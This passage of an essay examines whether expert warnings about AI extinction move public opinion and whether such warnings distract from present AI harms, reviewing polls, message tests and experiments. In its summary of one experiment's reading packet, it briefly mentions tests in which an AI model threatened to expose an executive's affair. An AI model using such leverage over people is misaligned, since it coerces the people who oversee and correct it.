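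A 2016 experiment by Shahzeen Attari and colleagues is closer to the situation of company researchers. People found a climate researcher less credible, and were less willing to follow the researcher's advice on saving energy, after learning that the researcher used a lot of energy at home. If people judge AI researchers the same way, Coxon gained credibility by resigning, and Hubinger, who said much the same thing but stayed at Anthropic, is less likely to be believed.

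## How do warnings change public opinion?

A warning can have at least four effects on the people who hear it, and researchers have to measure each one separately:

- *Awareness:* they know that experts see a danger.
- *Worry:* they fear it themselves.
- *Support for a policy:* they want a government or company to do something about it.
- *Action:* they sign a petition, write to a representative or change their vote.

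People who hear about AI, or even fear it, often don't treat it as a priority. By early spring 2026, 78 percent of American adults had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), but fewer were worried about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't name AI among those two issues. "Don't care" is a harsh way to describe them, because they may rank AI third or not see what their vote could do about it.

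### A test of 18 messages

The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and two partners tried to find out which warnings would get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested three short messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The online survey of 1,063 Americans ran on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each respondent answered 15 questions, which each showed four of the 18 messages at random. Respondents chose the most and the least compelling of the four, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind.

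Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. It forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale many would give every message high marks. The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

Jobs came first among the themes, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction, which did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

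The ranking of themes depends partly on how individual messages were worded. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole theme. Respondents picked the other two mental health messages as best about as often as worst. Because each theme had only three messages, better wording might have moved existential risk up a place or two, though probably not to the top.

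The test also measured which messages people preferred, not whether any of the 18 would move them to act, so the lowest-ranked message could still be useful and the top one useless. The test did not count signatures or letters. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected the risk with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. Even the winning theme may therefore worry people without leading to much action.

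The researchers have an interest in the result. Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in a five-country survey that June, so the test supported a strategy it was recommending. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a page on the study by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the partners, says the aim is to create "policy demand". But Trippenbach and colleagues believe that AI could cause extinction, and they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They would presumably have welcomed evidence that such warnings also work on the public, which makes their contrary result more credible. The result is more than a year old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test since the break-ins and resignations of 2026.

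### An hour at Harvard

A survey at Harvard gives more encouraging evidence about the effect of extinction warnings, at least on people who chose to hear one. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them filled in a survey both before and after.

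*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. The median exaggerates the change because people chose among seven ranges, so it could only jump from one range to the next. The mean rose by only about six points, to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The question also included the assumption that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates.

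Newcomers moved most.

| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The last row represents two people changing their minds, so it is weak evidence that experts become less worried. It does fit a result from Field, who gave AI experts articles about safety to read. Their concern rose slightly, but too little to attribute to the articles.

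The Harvard survey had no control group. Some people might have given a higher number the second time because they had just spent an hour thinking about the subject, or because they sensed what the speaker wanted. A comparison with an audience that heard a critic of Soares, or a lecture on another subject, would have shown how much of the change came from his argument. Soares is also one of the study's two authors. The second survey came right after the talk, so it can't show whether anyone still held the new opinion a week later.

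The share of the audience who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93 percent beforehand to 96 percent afterwards. Agreement had little room to rise, but the share who strongly agreed went from 73 to 85 percent. Nobody asked what audience members did later.

### Has anyone tested the nuclear comparison?

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of comparing AI with nuclear weapons, even though presidents, senators and Turing Award winners argue about the comparison.

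The closest experiment to a test of warnings is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' opinions of it. The 815 participants, all Americans without a background in computer science, answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI. Some read that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", and others read the same passage without the human verbs. The wording made almost no difference to their opinions.

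A separate group of 97 people read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet. It included a warning that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons", and it covered Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and tests in which an AI model threatened to expose an executive's affair. Readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. But nobody can tell which passage caused this change, and the result might have been the same without the sentence about nuclear weapons.

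The evidence is much stronger for the change in answers about society than for the change in answers about safety testing. Hou and colleagues measure its strength with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers about society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. For safety testing the figure was 37, and the questions asked before and after were different, which may explain some of the drop in those answers.

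The result on loss of control was inconclusive, probably for the same reason. The second set of statements was more extreme than the first (for example, that humans may be unable to turn advanced systems off), and agreement fell in all five groups. It fell least among the Doomsday readers, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the other groups. This suggests that the packet made people more worried about control, but Hou and colleagues did not test that comparison.

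In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) gave some Americans one sentence on how AI could improve lives and others one sentence, which they called the "Pandora's box" frame, on how it could disrupt lives and end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59 percent with the hopeful sentence, 55 percent with the frightening one and 58 percent with neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected the metaphors that members of the public choose for AI. These can help show how people see AI, but not what happens when an expert supplies the metaphor.

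No one has run the experiment needed to test the nuclear comparison, though it would cost little. Researchers could describe one danger in identical words to three groups, comparing it to nuclear weapons for the first, to a pandemic for the second, and to nothing for the third. They could then measure all four outcomes, including whether people click through to a petition. Until someone does this, claims that the nuclear comparison makes people take the danger seriously, or that it discourages them from acting, are guesses.

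### Fear, and something to do about it

Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly in public health. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues at Yale gave students pamphlets about tetanus, some with much more frightening descriptions than others. The more frightening pamphlets did more to change what students said about vaccination. But students were much more likely to get vaccinated if they also received a campus map with the health centre marked and were asked to work out when they could go. About 28 percent of these students got the injection, compared with 3 percent of those who received only a pamphlet.

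Kim Witte built the most widely used theory of such results in 1992. In this theory, how people react to a frightening message depends on four beliefs:

1. The danger is severe.
2. It could happen to me.
3. There is a remedy that works.
4. I am able to use it.

People tend to act against a danger when they believe that it is serious, that it could affect them, that something can be done about it, and that they are able to do it. People who believe only the first two are still afraid, and may get rid of the fear by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is a crank.

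Reviews of the research agree that frightening messages work better when they tell people what they can do, but disagree about what happens when they don't. Witte and Mike Allen concluded in 2000 that people reacted most defensively when they felt strong fear and little ability to help. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples totaling more than 27,000 people. They found that frightening messages had some effect even without such advice, though less, and they found no conditions in which fear backfired. Theirs was the larger review, so experts shouldn't assume that a frightening message about AI will do harm merely because it offers no remedy, though it may do less good.

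Evidence on climate change is more relevant to AI, because one person can't solve either problem alone. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a test of 11 kinds of message on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages were the best at getting people to share information on social media. Support for climate policy rose most when people wrote a letter to a member of a future generation. None of the 11 got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees. A message that people share widely may therefore do little to bring about the outcome the speaker wants.

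The September warnings about AI strongly supported the first two beliefs but did little to support the last two. Hubinger admitted that his company had no plan yet, and Amodei's remedies were for companies and governments to carry out. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take his job, compared the situation to *The Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." The atomic scientists who frightened Americans in 1946 had a similar difficulty, since their readers couldn't set up international control of the bomb themselves.

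For AI, the fourth belief is mostly about what people can do together, such as voting or joining a campaign. There is little research on this. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about agreement among scientists raised support for beneficial uses of AI, and it examines how that effect depends on people's belief in what scientists can achieve together. But these messages encourage support for AI, which is nearly the opposite of warning people about it.

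Trippenbach and colleagues offer a different explanation for the failure of extinction messages, based largely on terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded of death cling to their existing beliefs. They admit that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. The theory itself is also in some doubt, because in 2022 Richard Klein and colleagues reported that 21 laboratories had tried and failed to reproduce one of its classic findings. A simpler explanation is that people in October 2025 could picture losing a job more easily than they could picture a superintelligence, and knew of more things to ask for in response to job losses.

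### The polls of September 2026

Four large American polls came out in the three weeks after Coxon's resignation. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the American results of the Politico poll, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the results of the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The other two are CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

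| Poll | Date | Adults | On danger | On policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | 17% said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one | 48% for a pause, 31% for continuing |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | Most worried that AI would harm people on its own, and more that people would misuse it | Slow down, but don't stop |
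| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 | 39% said AI is having a negative impact on society | 55% called a slowdown good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | National sample | 73% were concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 86% for independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down |

Together, the polls show that the public is uneasy about AI and wants more caution, but not that three-quarters of Americans expect to die from AI. Quinnipiac's 73 percent combines the 38 percent who were very concerned and the 35 percent who were somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen. A person who thinks extinction very unlikely could honestly answer "somewhat concerned". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* likewise adds up three of the answers in Politico's poll, and the most common of the three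 was "moderate".

Poll results on policy also depend on the options offered. In Politico's poll, the argument for a pause was that AI is already advanced enough, and the argument for continuing was that better models would bring humanity great benefits, according to the Ukrainian-language Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). When Quinnipiac gave people four choices, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. People who wanted a slowdown could say so in Quinnipiac's poll but had to choose between pausing and continuing in Politico's. Respondents can also support a policy in a poll without giving anything up. On a question that did mention a tradeoff, nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States must not fall behind in AI even if keeping its lead meant taking risks,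 according to Irtafax.

Polls by CBS News and Quinnipiac both found that people fear human misuse of AI more than machines acting alone, by 52 to 33 percent in Quinnipiac's. Coxon and Hubinger had spent the month warning mainly about machines acting alone, so many people either hadn't taken in the details or had heard them and disagreed.

Most people have little or no trust in the leaders of the companies giving the warnings. In a Quinnipiac poll, 45 percent of respondents said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent said they had not much, and only 3 percent said they trusted them a lot. This distrust could lead people to dismiss Amodei's warning as marketing, or to conclude that executives like him need to be regulated. The 86 percent support for independent standards suggests that many people favor regulation. The trust question covered only executives, so it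 doesn't show whether the public trusts professors more.

### What moved, and when

Pollsters have to repeat a question in the same words to find out whether opinion has changed. Quinnipiac has done this by asking whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives.

| Quinnipiac release | More harm | More good |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% |
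| September 2026 | 53% | 34% |

The big change came before the summer's break-ins and the September warnings. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share of respondents who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. Respondents didn't feel better informed, as the share who said they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI went from 47 to 45 percent in the poll's trend tables. But 51 percent had used AI to research a topic by March, up from 37 percent. Personal experience and news about jobs may have soured opinion more than any expert did.

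The September warnings may have had an effect that this question does not measure. The question is about daily life, and someone who has just begun to fear extinction in 2030 may still expect AI to be useful day to day until then. Quinnipiac's March release has no figure for concern about survival, which may have risen sharply or not at all.

In polls by Reuters and Ipsos, the share of respondents who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since the two organizations began asking in March. The rise could easily be chance, because each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points and the difference between two polls has a margin of about 4.

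Comparing results from different pollsters can be misleading. In a March poll for NBC News, 26 percent of voters had a favourable view of AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). In July the firm HarrisX found 56 percent, as Barrab (2026) reported in *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*. The gap more likely comes from the answers each poll offered than from a change in opinion. In the NBC poll 28 percent were neither favourable nor unfavourable, compared with only 8 percent in the HarrisX poll.

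### Why a poll afterwards can't show what experts did

Even a clear jump in worry in September would not have shown that experts caused it. The break-ins, OpenAI's pause in training and President Trump's posts about a hoax had all happened since July, and candidates in the midterm elections were arguing about data centres. On 15 September, while Politico was still polling, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon headlined a public assembly on AI in Washington. A respondent who had become more worried that week could have been reacting to any of these.

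Public worry may also affect how much attention warnings get. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If those people turned out to be more worried than the rest, the news might have worried them, or they might have followed it because they were already worried. Editors also give more space to warnings when they know readers are anxious.

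Other countries don't provide a comparison group either. Politico also asked its questions in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France, and between 55 and 65 percent of people in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But the warnings had reached newspapers from Norway to Greece within days, so people in all six countries could already have seen them.

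Researchers can sometimes measure the effect of news if a survey is already under way when it breaks. If a pollster had interviewed a random sample of Americans every day from 5 to 11 September, researchers could have fairly compared the people interviewed before Coxon's post on the evening of the 8th with those interviewed just after it. The three polls with known dates began too late for that, and the fourth probably did too.

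An experiment would be more reliable. Researchers could show Hubinger's post to a random half of a sample and an unrelated post to the other half, then question everyone again a month later. The Annenberg Public Policy Center already interviews most of the same people every few months, and it finished its summer interviews on 19 July, just before the news of the break-ins. Its next round could show which of those people changed their minds over the autumn, but it would still be hard to establish why unless the center also varied what they read.

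## Do warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Mollick's complaint that existential risk is "stealing all the attention" is part of a dispute that is at least ten years old. The distraction claim is that extinction warnings reduce the attention, money or regulation that present harms receive. Evidence could support or undermine this causal claim, but most people who assert or deny it offer none.

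### How the claim spread

In October 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in Nature that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use. The claim became common in spring 2023, after the pause letter. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues answered the letter on 31 March in a statement for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. They called it dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" (DAIR 2023). They listed three harms that the letter had ignored: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power among a few people. They also objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes machines sound responsible for what companies do.

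This criticism was a little unfair, since the letter did mention propaganda and job losses. The four critics agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media. Instead of a pause, they wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models.

In May 2023 Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". In June a Nature editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", took up the claim and compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, pushes countries to race and weakens the case for regulation, and that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the discussion. The philosopher Price (2024)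 replied in *Big bang, low bar* that Nature had impugned the motives of leading scientists without assembling comparable expertise on the other side. He also asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk.

Few of the critics explained how warnings of extinction would distract from present harms. Blake Richards and three other researchers did so in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same issue.

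Politicians adopted the claim too. In February 2024, a UK House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. These issues included cyberattacks and disinformation, but the committee did not rule out a catastrophe.

### What Marcus and Mollick add

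Communications of the ACM reports that Marcus was one of the first people to sign the pause letter. In June 2023, according to the Taipei Times (2023), he said he wasn't very concerned about extinction, "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete". He worried more that companies were building systems they couldn't control well.

Marcus later blamed the people who warn of extinction for speeding up AI. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that their predictions gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival. As an example, he says that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned to Altman when Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for drones without human supervision. Altman signed a Pentagon contract that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes.

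Gary Marcus's first reaction to Coxon's resignation was fairly mild. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but called the account "disconcerting (and plausible)". He was harsher on 10 September 2026, when he wrote that a decade of "Doomer" talk had, on net, made the leading AI companies wealthier and more powerful, because investors put in billions more after every warning. He listed the pause letter, which he had signed, among the doomers' publicity successes.

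Mollick told Mills that if the panic about AI turns into "it's going to kill us all", nobody will be able to talk about anything else. His concern covers AI's possible benefits as well as its harms. He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, and he wants people to discuss how a technology that is damaging schools could become a universal tutor.

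Marcus's claim is mainly about money and power, and Mollick's is about public conversation. Either could be right even if the other is wrong. Investment figures would help test Marcus's claim, while testing Mollick's would require counting what people and politicians discuss.

### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the complaints into a formal argument:

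1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms that AI causes today.
3. So talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with present harms.

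The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues asked three questions about each of the four effects, and their answers were roughly these:

| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Did the warnings cause it? | Would it hurt work on present harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes | No evidence that they did | Not necessarily |
| Executives dominate the debate | Partly | Probably not, since they already had power | Possibly |
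| Companies steer discussion to the future | Little evidence | Probably not | Possibly, to some extent |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Little evidence | Probably not | In principle |

Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a simpler explanation for both the money and the alarm. Microsoft had already announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion, in January 2023, two months before the pause letter. Warnings may still attract investors by implying that AI is powerful, as Serazio argues, but the industry's enthusiasts also tell investors that AI is powerful.

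Marcus's case is stronger for earlier warnings. Musk and Altman helped to found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared Google would control superintelligence, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Without the earlier warnings, the two companies might not exist in their present form. But this suggests that the warnings sped up AI, not that they drew attention away from its present harms.

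On whether warnings of extinction give AI executives more influence over policy, Swoboda and colleagues point out that executives in other industries, such as tobacco, also had great influence, and that they usually played risks down. This shows that executives can be powerful without warning of extinction, but such warnings may still add to AI executives' influence. Ball thinks journalists defer too much to the industry and ignore its critics. The pattern may differ between countries. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of opinion articles in Sweden, found that academics rather than politicians were leading the debate there.

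The evidence on the third effect is thin. Swoboda and colleagues mention that in 2024 Google's chief executive called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable". They also cite a complaint that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about risks. Both are anecdotes, and the second concerns secrecy about all kinds of risk.

Their main example of the fourth effect is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks from the largest models. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites the legislature's passage of the same bill as evidence of the opposite, that fear of extinction has gained influence over policy. Both descriptions are accurate. Legislators spent time on the bill even though it was vetoed, so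 the case doesn't rule out that it displaced other work.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they accept there could be some tradeoffs. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make companies clean their training data, but that might do nothing to prevent a loss of control. Their criticism of the causal claims is convincing. But they often show only that governments have not ignored present harms, when the question is whether governments would have done more about them without the warnings. Coauthor Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

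### An experiment with headlines

The best evidence about individuals comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants:

- *Study 1*, on 1 February, had 3,000 Americans.
- *Study 2*, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
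- *Study 3*, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts: one group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

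Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. *Capability* measured whether AI will or could cause an outcome, *likelihood* whether the outcome will occur within ten years, and *impact* how significant it would be if it did. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the correction a few would probably have looked significant by chance.

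| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Study 3 also measured capability on a ten-point scale. The existential headlines raised the ratings by 0.31 for existential harm and 0.14 for immediate harm, but neither increase remained statistically significant after the correction.

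Reading about extinction made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause it, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result in the table does fit the distraction claim. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051, where the usual limit is 0.05). Study 3 had more participants and found a small rise. Its figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely, at least among Americans. Only Study 2 included British participants, and the article doesn't report whether they answered differently. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points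 on a ten-point scale, which is very small.

People rated existential and immediate risks about equal in impact, although most would presumably agree that human extinction is worse than a biased hiring program. They may have been rating how bad each risk felt rather than how much damage it would do.

The experiment has other limits. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas someone who followed the news in September 2026 saw extinction warnings for weeks. The published results cover only what participants said they believed. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, sign a petition and say which policies they supported. Those answers would come closer to measuring a tradeoff, but the article discusses only the three ratings.

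The experiment compared people who read extinction headlines with a group that read nothing, so it also leaves out part of what critics worry about. An editor who puts a story about extinction on the front page has to leave another story off, but the headlines in the experiment didn't replace any other story.

Hoes describes the finding cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

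### What the news covers

If extinction had crowded out everything else in the news, it should be near the top of any count of the harms journalists write about. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, made such a count for January 2022 to October 2024. They collected 42,853 English-language articles from national news outlets in 27 countries, and used a language model to pick out and summarise each negative effect of AI. This produced 47,731 effects from 16,312 articles, which they sorted into six categories. From most to least common, these were:

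1. Societal risks
2. Legal and rights-related risks
3. Content safety risks
4. Cognitive risks
5. Existential risks
6. Environmental risks

Existential risk came fifth, in a period that includes the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023, so journalists do not seem to have been writing only about that risk.

But this kind of count gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 20, and the extinction stories may have been the prominent ones. Allaham and colleagues also couldn't retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls, so some major newspapers may be missing. And their total covers almost three years, while it would take weekly counts to show whether coverage of discrimination fell when coverage of extinction rose.

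The count also ends almost two years before Coxon resigned. Mollick was talking about the autumn of 2026, when extinction was probably a much larger part of the news. He could be right about those months even if the claim was wrong in 2023.

### Legislatures, money and summits

*Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports on AI by committees in American states with research papers on how people interact with computers. Among the papers, 48 percent discussed AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human values, but none of the committee reports did. The shares were much closer for misinformation (46 percent of the papers and 44 percent of the reports) and for people relying too much on AI when making decisions (32 and 27 percent).

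These figures are good evidence that extinction had not dominated the agenda of state committees. But these committees apparently didn't take extinction warnings seriously, so the figures don't show how much of a legislature's time such warnings take up when politicians do.

The most systematic search for evidence that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms is an internet forum post from late 2023 by someone who works in AI governance. It compared new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants before and after the warnings of spring 2023. Swoboda and colleagues rely on this analysis for much of their case.

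It found that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and that members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. The bills are weak evidence that policymakers were paying attention to present harms, because members can introduce as many as they like but Congress has time to debate and pass only a few. The executive order is better evidence because officials had to negotiate what went into it.

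The analysis found no sign that organisations concerned with present harms were finding it harder to raise money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. The grants the analysis lists for Gebru's institute fell, from $2 million from two foundations in 2021 to $1.1 million from one of them in 2023. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

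The search data were mixed. When search interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), interest in AI and copyright fell by an estimated 0.3 standard deviations, while interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and interest in Emily Bender by 0.4. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates assume that only general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, and the author admits that this isn't true.

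The analysis makes a collapse in support for work on present harms look very unlikely, at least in 2023. It is less informative about a slower or smaller effect. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so they may have planned the August grants before the warnings. Interest in everything to do with AI was also rising after ChatGPT, so work on present harms could have grown, but by less than it would have without the warnings. The author leans towards the side that worries about extinction, but reported the copyright result, which is awkward for that side.

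The AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is the clearest case in which extinction took up most of an agenda. Three of its four discussions about risks covered subjects related to catastrophe, such as loss of control, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British organisers said they did not want to minimise other harms, and that existing international and national bodies were better placed to deal with them. This division of labour is reasonable if those bodies do the work. But without the warnings of extinction, there might have been no summit, and so no discussion of fairness there.

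*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* cites a gift of more than $600 million to the Future of Life Institute as another sign of the influence of existential risk. It dates the gift to 2024, when the press reported it, but Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made it in 2021, so the warnings of 2023 can't have attracted it. In the same month, Buterin gave Covid relief in India a sum that was even larger on paper, which suggests that the institute's main competitors for his money may have been causes outside AI.

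### Why a legislature differs from a survey respondent

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but doesn't settle whether warnings of extinction draw agendas, funding and regulation away from present harms. A survey respondent can give every risk the top score, but a committee with 20 days for hearings can't spend all 20 on each of two subjects, and a regulator with ten AI specialists has to decide what they will work on.

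Even so, a fixed amount of time doesn't guarantee that present harms lose out, because warnings may persuade a legislature to spend more time on AI as a whole. Suppose it used to spend all its AI time on present harms. After the warnings, the total is *g* times as large and a share *s* goes to extinction. Then

time for present harms, compared with before = *g* × (1 − *s*)

If present harms previously received all the time spent on AI risk, and extinction now takes 40 percent, present harms gain time only if the total grows by more than two-thirds. If the total doubles and extinction takes 60 percent, present harms lose a fifth of their time. The extra hours could come from other subjects, such as housing or farming.

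To test whether warnings of extinction distracted a real legislature, researchers would have to estimate what it would have done without them. Political decisions usually have several possible causes. When the European Union postponed some of its rules on high-risk AI in 2026, for example, someone who believed the warnings were a distraction could have blamed them, but companies had their own reasons to want a delay.

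Research on other threats supports the distinction between concern and attention. In 2023 Matthew Sisco and colleagues used data from the Covid pandemic to test psychologists' hypothesis that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear pushes out an old one. People who worried more about Covid did not worry less about climate change, but attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid rose. If the same is true of AI, Hoes and Gilardi's finding about concern and Mollick's complaint about attention could both be correct.

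### Could alarm about extinction help?

The opposite hypothesis is that fear of one AI risk makes people more willing to act on the others. Hoes and Gilardi found some support for this in Study 1, where headlines about extinction also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. The effect was smaller in Study 3 and was not statistically significant after correction, so it may be weak or absent.

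In 2023, Arvind Narayanan wrote that claims of existential risk had been "strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms", as Techdirt reported. In 2025, after Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, he said publicly that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the claim was wrong about political coalitions as well as individuals. His example was Biden's executive order, where he saw people worried about safety and people worried about ethics benefiting from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

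Warnings of extinction could plausibly draw attention to present harms too. A politician who becomes alarmed about extinction may ask for audits, disclosure of training methods and more staff for regulators, which would also help with fraud or discrimination. Journalists who report an extinction warning often call a critic for the other side. The forum analysis found that Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic, all gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time of the 2023 warnings. ChatGPT had made the subject more popular, so the warnings may not have caused this growth, but their critics clearly didn't lose their audience.

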